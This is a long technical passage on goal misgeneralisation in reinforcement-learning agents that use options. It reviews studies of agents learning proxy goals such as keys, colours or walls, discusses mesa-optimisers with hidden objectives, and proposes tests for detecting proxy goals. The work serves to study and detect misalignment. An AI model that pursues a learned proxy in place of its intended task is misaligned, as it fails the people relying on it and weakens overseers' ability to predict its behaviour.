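Selecting features is hardest when two of them always change at the same time. Suppose a gate opens whenever the agent takes the key. Either change alone would raise the novelty by 0.6, and both together also raise it by 0.6.

Replacing one feature at a time fails here. If the agent restores only the key, the open gate still makes the state novel, so the score does not fall. The same happens if it restores only the gate. The method would discard both features, although together they explain the whole increase. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when features contribute roughly independently, which is one reason they use Shapley values in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

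With two features, there are two possible orders, so the key's Shapley value is

$$\psi_{\text{key}} = \tfrac12\,(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(0.6 - 0.6) = 0.3.$$

The gate also gets 0.3. If the agent keeps both, the subgoal requires the key to be missing and the gate to be open. In a new level where the key does not open the gate, the agent could take the key without ever triggering the classifier.

In practice, the novelty network may respond more strongly to one of the two. Bagaria and colleagues adjusted their images before estimating novelty because bright objects, such as a white skull, could otherwise get too much of the credit. If the gate were brighter and the agent kept only the gate, the option's target would be an open gate, regardless of how it came to be open. This would be both a reward error and a termination error.

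More data from the same levels would not help, because the key and gate always appear together in them. *Learning Transferable Sub-goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features* (De Mello Koch, Bagaria and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of features as under-specified when the agent has seen only one context, since the agent does not know what tasks will come later. That paper's method trains several classifiers for each subgoal, while the 2026 method builds one classifier from one positive example.

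The researchers mention two further limitations: their tools for dividing up the image favour objects over other kinds of feature, and some subgoals depend on things the agent cannot control, such as moving enemies.

### The yellow-gem maze

Even with a correct reward, the policy has to learn which features to follow. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because its features are simpler for the network to learn or because it brings reward more often. Researchers have measured which features flat agents follow when those features no longer occur together, but they have not done this for discovered options.

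The first such test was the yellow-gem maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line placed at random locations, so it could not use location as a proxy. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent preferred the gem 89 per cent of the time ($n = 102$), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. This looked like a general preference for colour.

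Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less general explanation. They first noticed that the comparison was uneven because the agent received a shrunken image in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They then redesigned the objects, simplified the maze, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

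Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when the researchers made it green. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it will go to the gem whatever its shape.

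The choice of grid was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Much of the rest is unexplained, though at least one agent may have learned to recognise shape.

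Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An agent with many options might have more chances to acquire such a preference. Bagaria and colleagues' agent ended up with around 200 options in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If each option had an independent 1-in-512 chance of acquiring such a preference, about a third of such agents would have at least one option that did. Options that share a network are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

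### Goals learned one after another

Brown and Young studied how an agent's preferences depend on its whole training history. Their agents learned to reach an object in an 8 × 8 maze, receiving a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. A further 190 agents trained with an unrewarded distractor object in at least some stages, bringing the total to 298.

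The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on as a goal. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

A score difference of 1 corresponds to choosing $A$ about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had never required the agents to choose between these objects, so their preferences could easily have been inconsistent.

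Agents generally favoured shape over colour, but the strength of this preference depended on the particular shape and colour, and on the training goal. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Neither a preference for shape nor a preference for colour is therefore a general rule.

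Early goals also persisted: an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a weaker preference for the new one. An agent that learned a red diamond before a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could change the result substantially if they shared a feature, but had little effect otherwise.

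### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of how training changes an agent's preferences. The model describes an object by a list $\boldsymbol\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The agent's preferences depend on ten hidden numbers, $\mathbf w$, and a matrix $S$ that controls how readily training changes the value of each feature. The value of an object is

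$$v = \boldsymbol\phi \cdot S\mathbf w,$$

and the chance that the agent reaches the object, when there is nothing else to reach, is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

The model simulates training by adjusting $\mathbf w$ to make reaching the goal more likely, with a bonus of strength $\tau$ for keeping some randomness. The adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. For a goal $\boldsymbol\phi_g$ with no distractor, the result is

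$$\mathbf w_{\text{new}} = \mathbf w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \boldsymbol\phi_g \cdot S\mathbf w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^\top \boldsymbol\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^\top \boldsymbol\phi_g.$$

Many settings of $\mathbf w$ would give the goal a value of $1/\tau$, and training projects $\mathbf w$ onto the nearest one. Anything the agent already values can therefore remain unless learning the new goal happens to change it.

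To follow the effect on individual features, we can use the matrix $M = SS^\top$, which measures how similar the network treats them as being. Each feature gains value in proportion to its similarity to the goal:

$$\text{gain} = \text{shortfall} \times \frac{\text{similarity of the feature to the goal}}{\text{similarity of the goal to itself}}.$$

The shortfall is the gap between the goal's current value and $1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81 per cent of the time. For red, cross and diamond, in that order, the fitted similarities are

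$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4.516 & -0.414 & 0.352 \\ -0.414 & 8.882 & -0.792 \\ 0.352 & -0.792 & 3.500 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose all values start at zero and the goal is a red cross. The goal's similarity to itself is the sum of the four entries for red and cross, $4.516 + 8.882 - 2(0.414) = 12.570$. The feature "cross" has a similarity of $8.882 - 0.414 = 8.468$ to the goal, so it gains $1.43 \times 8.468/12.570 \approx 0.97$, while "red" gains only 0.47.

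If the agent learns the red diamond first, red is then worth 0.80 and cross is worth −0.20, so a red cross already has a value of 0.60. The shortfall is only 0.83, and "cross" gains 0.56 instead of 0.97.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

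After both stages, the red diamond is worth 1.67 and the red cross 1.43. If the agent met both, the model predicts that it would choose the diamond, its old goal, about 56 per cent of the time, even though it was trained most recently on the cross. The fitted model starts from slightly negative hidden values instead of zero, which makes the contrast larger.

The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome was equally likely. Using only the latest goal raised the error to 0.204, so the earlier goal matters. Leaving out the order of the goals raised it only to 0.153, so the evidence that the model captures the effect of order is much weaker.

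Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change an agent's preference, any single agent's behaviour may be partly due to chance. The overall patterns are more reliable because they average over many combinations of goals.

### From goals to options

These results concern errors in the policy. Brown and Young's agents always received a correct reward from the environment, so the experiments cannot show which features a learned intrinsic reward or termination function would depend on.

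Early subgoals could affect later ones in the same way only if the options shared weights. An option with its own network, trained from scratch, could not inherit an earlier option's preferences through its weights. Bagaria and colleagues' method is closer to Brown and Young's setup, because the agent adds options one at a time and trains them all in the same network. But that network also receives the current subgoal as an input, which helps it distinguish the options, and the agent continues to practise earlier subgoals. Brown and Young's agents had no such input and never returned to their first goal. Both differences would probably weaken the influence of early subgoals.

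Wayfarer fits less well because it trains its ten options at the same time, with a shared encoder but separate outputs, so no option is learned before the others. However, each option's intrinsic reward changes over time. An option that learned to seek ropes under an early version of its reward might keep some of that preference under a later one, much as Brown and Young's agents kept theirs. But Wayfarer and the agent of Bagaria and colleagues both learn by estimating the value of each action, while Brown and Young used PPO and left value-based algorithms to future work.

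Their model also assumes that the values of an object's features add up, which works for colours and shapes. But some discovered subgoals are combinations of conditions. In a grid world with locked doors, Bagaria and colleagues' agent set itself the subgoal of being in a certain room while the key was in the hallway. This subgoal requires both conditions, so a sum of separate values could not fully describe it.

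## How the choice among options can serve a proxy goal

Even if every option still works as it did in training, the policy over options may keep choosing one that no longer helps with the task. The direct evidence for this failure comes from flat agents, though studies of hierarchical agents have measured several parts of the mechanism.

### Keys and Chests

The closest precedent is Keys and Chests, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent gathered keys it did not need. Each chest uses up one key, so whichever is scarcer limits how many chests the agent can open. In a training level with, say, 4 keys and 8 chests, every key lets the agent open one more chest. In a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, only the first four keys let it open another chest.

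To act correctly in both levels, the agent has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain. The simpler rule of fetching any key that is left works almost as well in training. The discount factor of 0.999 also does little to discourage unnecessary trips.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal partly because it encountered keys more often than rewards. Its average return in levels with many keys was much lower than in training. Unlike reaching the end wall in CoinRun, collecting keys did not coincide perfectly with reward, because an agent that collected every key but opened no chests would have earned nothing. An agent can therefore learn a proxy that only roughly matches the task.

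A hierarchical agent with separate options for fetching a key and opening a chest would fail in the same way as the flat agent if its policy over options ranked "fetch a key" first whenever a key was left. Separating the skills from the choice between them would not give the agent more information about when keys stop being useful, so there is no obvious reason for it to choose better.

### When choices and value estimates disagree

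The CoinRun agent ran through the permeable end wall even though its critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. Langosco and colleagues warn that such a mismatch between an agent's behaviour and its critic's estimates could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true values.

Whether this can happen in the choice among options depends on how the agent chooses. Wayfarer takes the option or action with the highest estimated value, so its choices match its estimates, apart from noise. If it had learned the critic's proxy, it would presumably have stayed at the wall. An agent that trains its policy over options separately from its value estimates could behave more like the CoinRun agent, choosing wrongly in a new level even though its estimates were right.

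Liu and Jing measured how often option-critic agents chose the wrong option. They looked for states where the agent preferred an option that was stuck on a bad action, although another of its options would have taken a good one. This happened in 17.6 per cent of states when the agent had two options, 32.9 per cent when it had four and 42.7 per cent when it had eight. With eight options, this error was far more common than having no good option. The agents were still in the grid where they had trained, so these are failures of learning, not generalisation, but they show that an agent can have a suitable option and regularly fail to choose it.

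### Instrumental proxies

Langosco and colleagues class the agent's goal as instrumental because keys are useful only for what they make possible. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the ways a proxy can be causally related to the task.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term side-effect alignment for cases where pursuing the proxy causes success at the task. Its example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. The robot keeps floors clean until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. In instrumental alignment, success at the task causes success at the proxy. A robot that aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor, because the floor is the easiest source of dust, until it comes across the soil in a potted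 plant. More generally, a third factor can promote both the proxy and the task.

The keys agent is an example of side-effect alignment because keys cause chests to open, even though the other paper uses the word "instrumental". An agent that pursued a doorway or a tool that leads to reward would be another example. CoinRun is closer to the general case, since running right brought the agent to both the wall and the coin.

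Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour proxies. An agent that valued only the final goal would have to keep working out which intermediate steps served it, and valuing a proxy avoids some of this work. They imagine a child who cares only about reproducing. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that the injury would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Options save computation in a similar way. Once an agent has learned that the option for reaching a door is valuable, it does not have to work out again what lies beyond the door. This helps only while the door continues to lead to reward. In a complex environment, this approach saves more computation, but there are also more possible proxies.

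Their example of a button and a lamp shows why a correct reward may not prevent a proxy goal. In training, pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward for the light. An agent that values presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by their behaviour, and these two behave identically. In either case, a policy over options would learn a high value for a "press the button" option. If someone disconnected the lamp, that value would stay high until further learning lowered it.

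### Is an option a hidden optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a more specific possibility, that a trained network itself becomes an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser's objective emerges from training, and no programmer specifies it.

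Most options are not mesa-optimisers, even though each has its own subgoal, because they do not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues compare a system that was optimised but runs no search to a bottle cap, which keeps water in because people designed it to. An option that outputs a learned action for each position in a room also runs no search. Wayfarer's options pick the action with the highest learned value out of 18, which is a very shallow search at most.

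An option's objective is also less hidden than a mesa-objective. Wayfarer's designers did not choose its subgoals, but they wrote the formula that turns each learned feature into an intrinsic reward, so they can compute what each option was trained to increase. The option may still pursue something else in a new level, since its policy can misgeneralise, but designers have no such formula for a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimiser is a network that implements an optimisation algorithm, not a subsystem or "subagent" inside the network. Whether an agent is divided into options or trained as a single network therefore does not determine whether it is a mesa-optimiser.

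Agents that plan with models of their options, such as the reward-respecting agents of Sutton and colleagues, search using a procedure their designers wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimisation and think it could reduce the incentive for a network to learn its own search. They add that training will still not determine what a learned model of the objective predicts in unfamiliar situations.

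Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments do not demonstrate it. An agent that picks the door option out of habit would arrive at the same wrong place as one that plans a route through the door. If something blocked the usual route, the two would behave differently, because the planner could find another way to the wrong place.

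### A worked example: the door and the exit

A constructed example shows how much such a choice could cost. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit, and the discount factor is 0.95. In training, a door is 10 steps from the start and the exit is 5 steps beyond it. The agent has learned one option for going to the door and another for going from there to the exit. It reaches the exit on the 15th step, so 14 factors of 0.95 discount the reward:

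$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.488.$$

In a new level, the exit is 3 steps from the start, on the side away from the door. The best return is therefore $0.95^2 \approx 0.903$. An agent that pursues the proxy goes to the door, continues to where the exit used to be, and stays there. Its return is 0, although both options work exactly as they did in training.

A second agent has the right goal but cannot see the exit from the start. It heads for the door and finds out where the exit is after one step. Its return depends on how soon it can abandon the door option.

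| Behaviour in the new level | Steps to the exit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the exit | 3 | 0.903 |
| Turns back after 1 step | 5 | 0.815 |
| Turns back after 5 steps | 13 | 0.540 |
| Turns back when the door option ends | 23 | 0.324 |
| Pursues the proxy | Never arrives | 0 |

If the agent has to finish the option, it walks 10 steps to the door, 10 steps back and 3 more to the exit, for a return of $0.95^{22} \approx 0.324$. Turning back at once would have given it 0.815. It gets the lower return because it is committed to the option, although its goal is correct throughout. For the first ten steps, though, it follows the same path as the agent with the proxy goal.

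Training may not correct the proxy if levels like the new one are rare, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for distinguishing levels in general. Here the proxy costs about 0.903 in each such level, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can leave it in place if fewer than

$$\frac{0.01}{0.903} \approx 1.1\%$$

of the training levels resemble the new one. The agent that turns back only at the door loses about 0.579 in each unusual level, so training could overlook its problem at rates of up to about 1.7 per cent.

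### Commitment and interruption

The usual remedy for committing to an option is to let the agent interrupt it. Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998), in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, proved a basic theorem about how much an agent can gain by switching flexibly between the controllers it already has. Klissarov and colleagues describe a rule that interrupts an option whenever continuing it has a lower value than choosing again. If the options stay fixed, this rule never does worse than running each option to its end. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise reward per step instead of discounted return. In its example, an agent follows an option towards a hallway but drops it just above a goal, when another option becomes more valuable.

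In the door example, the rule solves the second agent's problem. One step from the start, continuing to the door and then turning back is worth $0.95^{21} \approx 0.341$, while choosing again is worth $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, so the rule interrupts the option immediately.

The interruption rule does not help the agent with the proxy, because its estimates still describe the training levels. By those estimates, continuing to the door and the old exit is worth $0.95^{13} \approx 0.513$, while stepping back to the start and starting again is worth 0.463, so the rule does not interrupt. Even if the agent chose again at every step, it would choose the door every time.

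Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that commitment can also affect what the policy over options learns. If an agent trains while running every option to its end, it learns the choices that are best under that restriction. Different choices may be better once it can switch freely, particularly where chance events can make another option more valuable halfway through. Their constructed gridworld has a reward of −1 per step, and the expected returns are:

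| | Runs each option to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run options to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Policy trained to choose at every step | −14 | −8 |

Allowing interruption saves one step on average, and retraining the policy over options to use it saves three more. But if the retrained policy has to run each option to its end, it does worse than the original policy. A low return in a new level can therefore have at least three causes other than a faulty option: the agent may have to finish options it should abandon, its policy may have been trained for a different way of running options, or it may be pursuing a proxy goal.

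These guarantees may not hold in a hierarchy with more than two levels, where choosing again from the top can make matters worse because the lower levels may be optimising different rewards. Liu and Jing's theorem also assumes that the policy was optimal for the way it originally ran its options, and an agent that has carried a proxy into a new level does not meet that condition.

### How the available options bias exploration

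The agent could correct the proxy by finding the exit in its new position, but its options affect how likely it is to do so. In a straight-corridor version of the door example, the exit is 3 steps to the left of the start and the door is 10 steps to the right. An agent that steps left or right at random reaches the exit before the door with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

Now let the agent choose at random between stepping left, stepping right and running the door option to its end. If $h(x)$ is the chance of reaching the exit first from position $x$, then

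$$h(x) = \tfrac13\,h(x-1) + \tfrac13\,h(x+1),$$

because the third choice always leads to the door. From the start, the chance is about

$$\left(\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\right)^{3} \approx 0.056.$$

Adding one option reduced the figure from 77 per cent to less than 6 per cent. Adding another that runs to the left end of the corridor, and so passes the exit, would bring it back up to about 51 per cent. The bias comes from having an incomplete set of options, which gives an advantage to methods that train a pair of options for each feature, one in each direction.

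If the unusual levels make up 1 per cent of training, such an agent will fail to find the exit in many of them, at least at first. The levels that could correct the proxy goal will then have even less influence on training than their 1 per cent share.

Experiments have found milder forms of this bias. Machado and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal and let it choose Laplacian options as well as single actions when it acted at random. The policy it learned used only single actions. The options usually improved that policy, but the exceptions occurred when the agent had only a few options, which suggests that a narrow set can impair a policy that never uses them.

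*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* tested an agent that discovered a new option every 1,000 steps and learned how much task reward each one brought. In a world of nine rooms, this agent did better in most runs than one that used its options only for exploration, but much worse in a few. In one of the bad runs, it came close to the goal early on, but switched to another option that led it away before it could take the last few single steps. Overestimating the value of an option does more damage than overestimating that of a single action, because the agent follows the option for longer.

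Interruption rules can add to the problem when the agent has only estimates of the true values. Suppose the agent is due to try an option whose estimated value is low because the agent has hardly used it. If the current option looks better, the rule may keep that option running, so the agent never tries the alternative. In their option-critic study, Liu and Jing constructed a case with two options in which the agent loses at least $(T-2)/64$ in reward this way over $T$ steps, or about 15,600 over a million steps. An agent that chose afresh at every step would lose at most about 890. This is a worst case, and the rule helps in other cases.

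### How options leave traces in single actions

If one option caused a proxy goal, deleting it would be the simplest fix. This might not be enough in Wayfarer, because the agent also learns to reproduce what its options do.

When Wayfarer's main network starts an option, the memory buffer records the option as the choice for that step. For each later step while the option runs, the buffer records only the single action that the option's policy took. Options run for five steps on average, so about four-fifths of the experience gathered under them trains the values of single actions. Lintunen and Machado designed it this way to preserve useful behaviour as the options change.

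The researchers examined one run of *Montezuma's Revenge* to see whether the agent's preferences moved from options to single actions. At successive stages of training, they counted how often the main network ranked an option highest for the stored observations from each room. Choosing at random among the agent's 10 options and 18 actions would select an option about 36 per cent of the time. The agent strongly preferred options shortly after finding a new room, then turned to single actions as the room became familiar.

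If a Wayfarer-like agent trained on the original door levels, its door option would generate many successful walks to the door, and these would raise the values of the single steps along the way. Deleting the option would leave those values unchanged, so the agent could still walk to the door one step at a time. This follows from how the agent learns, but no experiment has tested it. Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version that had no options, but they trained that version from scratch, so the comparison does not show what a fully trained agent would do if it lost an option.

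Experience with single actions can also change the values of options. In one experiment in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, the agent took only single actions while learning, and it updated an option's value whenever its own action matched what the option would have done. The researchers then let it choose options using these values, which it had learned without running any option. It improved faster at first than an agent that had options for reaching doorways, but it kept to inferior routes for longer. An agent could therefore come to prefer a proxy option before ever using it.

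### The case that options make correction easier

Options arguably make a wrong goal easier to correct, because the agent gets another chance to choose each time an option ends. Wayfarer would have about three chances on the 15 steps to the old exit, so it would have to make the same mistake several times to complete the trip. Lintunen and Machado also point out that an agent that learns the values of options can ignore those that don't help.

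The agent may also be able to relearn its choices without relearning its skills. In the door example, the agent needs to change only two choices: going to the door from the start, and going from the door to the old exit. A flat agent has to revise its behaviour along the whole 15-step route, and the same network may contain skills it should keep, such as avoiding obstacles. Veeriah and colleagues froze their agent's options and successfully trained a new policy over them for new tasks. In the gridworld of Liu and Jing, the improvement from −11 to −8 came from changing only the policy over options.

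Both results involved further training on the task reward. Without that training, choosing again helps only if the agent observes something that changes its choice. At the door, the agent with the proxy goal sees what it always saw in training, and its estimates still favour the old exit. If it keeps learning, it first has to find the new exit, which the door option makes less likely. An agent like Wayfarer would also have to unlearn the single steps that lead to the door, so the skills and the choices are less separate than the argument assumes.

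## Detecting a proxy goal in an agent with options

In situations where the task and a proxy goal require the same actions, observing more runs cannot show which one an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Two different rewards can be consistent with everything an agent has done so far, even though they would lead to different behaviour in some unseen situation.

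Suppose we want to know whether an option goes to a key or to the foot of the ladder where the key always lay in training. Assume that an option goes to its target in 90 per cent of runs and to the other place in the rest. In the training levels both places are the same, so even a thousand runs leave the odds where they started. If we then put the key and the ladder at opposite ends of a corridor, and the option goes to the ladder in eight runs out of ten, the odds shift towards the ladder by a factor of

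$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{8-2} = 9^6 \approx 530{,}000.$$

Ten runs in a distinguishing level therefore give more evidence than any number of runs in training. But the calculation compares only the two candidates we thought of. If the ladder was always at the right-hand end, an option that walks right would produce the same result.

### The agents-and-devices test

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation uses a test that comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a path. An agent, in their sense, acts to reach a goal, while a device reacts to whatever is in front of it according to fixed rules. If $\tau$ is the path, $R$ a possible goal, $d$ a possible device, and $\eta$ the weight given to each in advance, the two explanations assign the path the probabilities

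$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Langosco and colleagues define a policy as misgeneralising if its task reward is low in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

They tested this in a 20 × 20 grid, treating every accessible cell as a possible goal. For each goal, they assumed an agent that usually takes a best action and sometimes takes another, and averaged over all possible error rates. A device chose its action based on the type of cell ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty cell. The scores below are negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better explanation.

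| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old goal position, the gap of 15.9 makes the goal-directed explanation about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation. Neither explanation fits the random path well. Its device score is close to 69.3, the score for assigning equal probability to all four directions for 50 steps. A verdict of "device" can therefore simply mean that the test found no goal.

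The test classified all four paths correctly, but Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with simple rules instead of training agents to produce them. The experiment shows that the formula can separate clear cases, but it is weaker evidence of how well the formula classifies the mixed behaviour of a trained network.

The calculation also requires the best action in every state for every possible goal. This is easy for 400 cells. In a game where 30 yes-or-no features describe the state, there are more than a billion combinations, and each could be a goal. A more realistic version would train a network on each candidate reward and compare its behaviour with the agent's. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run, so 100 candidates would take at least 3,000 hours. That is feasible for a short list, but someone still has to choose the candidates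 and decide in advance how plausible each one is.

### Scoring each option and the whole agent

An agent with options changes its target whenever one option ends and another with a different subgoal begins, which can cause the test to misclassify it. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a figure heads for one balloon, then turns towards another before reaching it. The device score of 64.5 is lower than the 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, so the test would confidently classify the figure as a device. If the goal may change along the way, the agent score drops to 30.3 and the test classifies the figure as an agent instead. Orseau and colleagues allow for such changes with a "switching prior", under which the goal changes at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Langosco and colleagues left this prior out, which suited their single-goal paths but could make a competent hierarchical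 agent look like a capability failure.

With options, researchers don't have to infer the changes, because they can log when each option starts and stops. They could then apply the test at two levels, although nobody appears to have done so. For each option $o$, they would collect paths $\tau_o$ from runs of that option alone and compare candidate goals by

$$\eta(R \mid \tau_o) \propto p(\tau_o \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

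The same calculation on complete episodes would score candidate goals for the whole agent. If the end wall fits the runs of a coin option better than the coin does, the option itself has the wrong target. If the coin fits those runs better but the wall fits the complete episodes better, the problem lies in how the agent chooses or switches options.

Very short runs are not enough to identify an option's target, because a typical Wayfarer run of five steps to the right fits every target further to the right. Researchers would have to disable termination so that the option keeps running. This takes the option into states it may rarely have reached in training, so aimless behaviour late in a long run is weak evidence of how the option works in normal use.

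An agent may also have the right goal but a wrong belief. For example, it may walk to where the exit used to be because its map is outdated. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that gaps between an agent's internal model and its environment limit what we can infer about its goals from behaviour. The paper therefore looks inside language-model agents for their map and plan during a navigation task, and judges their actions against that map. A simpler precaution is to include test levels where the agent can see the exit from the start.

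Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a less demanding measure than the likelihood test. They measure the agent's return under the proxy goal but never train on it. Low task return with high proxy return suggests goal misgeneralisation, while low return on both suggests a capability failure. In Keys and Chests, they found it hard to define a proxy goal, so they counted the keys the agent carried. Their distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving keys too much priority.

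### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment would use one large, connected version of a CoinRun level, with the coin always beside the end wall during training. Start positions and enemies would vary between episodes, because an agent that memorises one route will probably not act competently anywhere else.

Wayfarer would be a suitable option-discovery agent, and Lintunen and Machado's version without options would be a suitable flat agent. Both would have the same image inputs, network size and amount of experience. Options can speed up learning, so comparing saved copies of the agents that had reached the same task return would also help. Each design needs many training runs, perhaps 20, because the random seed can affect the result. Control agents of both designs would train with the coin in random places, to confirm that the test levels are solvable.

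After training, the researchers would stop all learning and run each option alone from many starting points, with termination disabled. They would treat the places where an option settles, and the features it increases, as candidate proxies. The agent's training history could suggest others, as in the predictions of Brown and Young. The researchers would then build new levels that separate the coin from one candidate at a time, and equally unfamiliar levels that keep the two together. Good performance on the levels that keep them together would show that the agent is still capable in new surroundings.

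In every level, researchers would record the task return, the return for each candidate proxy, and every choice of option. They would also need the invisible-coin baseline. Detecting small effects requires many levels. With success rates near 57 per cent, a difference of 3.63 percentage points, the size found in the follow-up CoinRun study, reaches two standard errors only with about 1,500 levels per condition.

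Suppose an agent has one option trained to reach the coin and another trained to reach the wall, and it often misses a moved coin. Changing one part at a time would help to find the cause:

| Measurement or change | Wrong option target | Wrong choice of option | Commitment only | Capability failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return | High | High | High at first, with the coin reached late | Low |
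| Run the coin option alone | Goes to the wall | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | No consistent destination |
| Force the coin option at the start | Still misses the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Still misses the coin |
| Let the agent choose again at every step | Little change | Little change | Gets the coin sooner | Little change |
| Swap in a coin option from the control group | Gets the coin if it selects that option | Little change | Little change | Gets the coin only if the old option was the incompetent part |

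Commitment should matter most when the coin comes into view after the agent has started the wall option. Real agents may have several of these faults at once, so fixing one might not restore the task return.

Removing the wall option is a useful further test, but the result would be hard to interpret if the agent still walked to the wall. The option might have been irrelevant, or the agent might already have learned values for single actions that reproduce the option's behaviour, as can happen in Wayfarer.

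The agent might also have no option for reaching the coin. To check, the researchers could briefly retrain only the policy over options in the new levels. A quick recovery would suggest that the agent already had the necessary skills, which Shah and colleagues also require for goal misgeneralisation.

With ten options and several candidates for each, some will match the agent's path by chance. The researchers should therefore choose candidates in one half of the test levels and confirm them in the other. Comparing option agents with flat agents would show whether options make the problem worse. If both were equally capable in new levels and the option agents earned no more proxy return, that would count against the concern, at least for this method and environment.

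The experiment can still miss a proxy that no test level separates from the coin. If an option is based on a learned feature, researchers can use the option's intrinsic reward as the proxy return, even if nobody knows what the feature represents. It is harder to build a level that separates an unidentified feature from the task, but an automatic search for levels where the agent does badly might help.

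### Subgoals decoded into images

Some hierarchical agents can display their subgoals. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, an agent that learns a model of its environment from camera images. Every eight steps, one part of the agent, the manager, picks a subgoal, represented as a list of numbers. Another part, the worker, earns an intrinsic reward for making the agent's state resemble that subgoal. The learned model can turn the numbers back into a picture of the subgoal.

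In one maze, these pictures showed a purple wall halfway along the route, then the reward object, then the wall behind the object. In another environment, a short animation played each time the agent collected the reward and teleported to a random place. The manager set this animation as the subgoal. That subgoal works in training because the animation always follows the reward, but it would be a proxy if something else could trigger the animation. Without the picture, researchers might not have thought to test for this.

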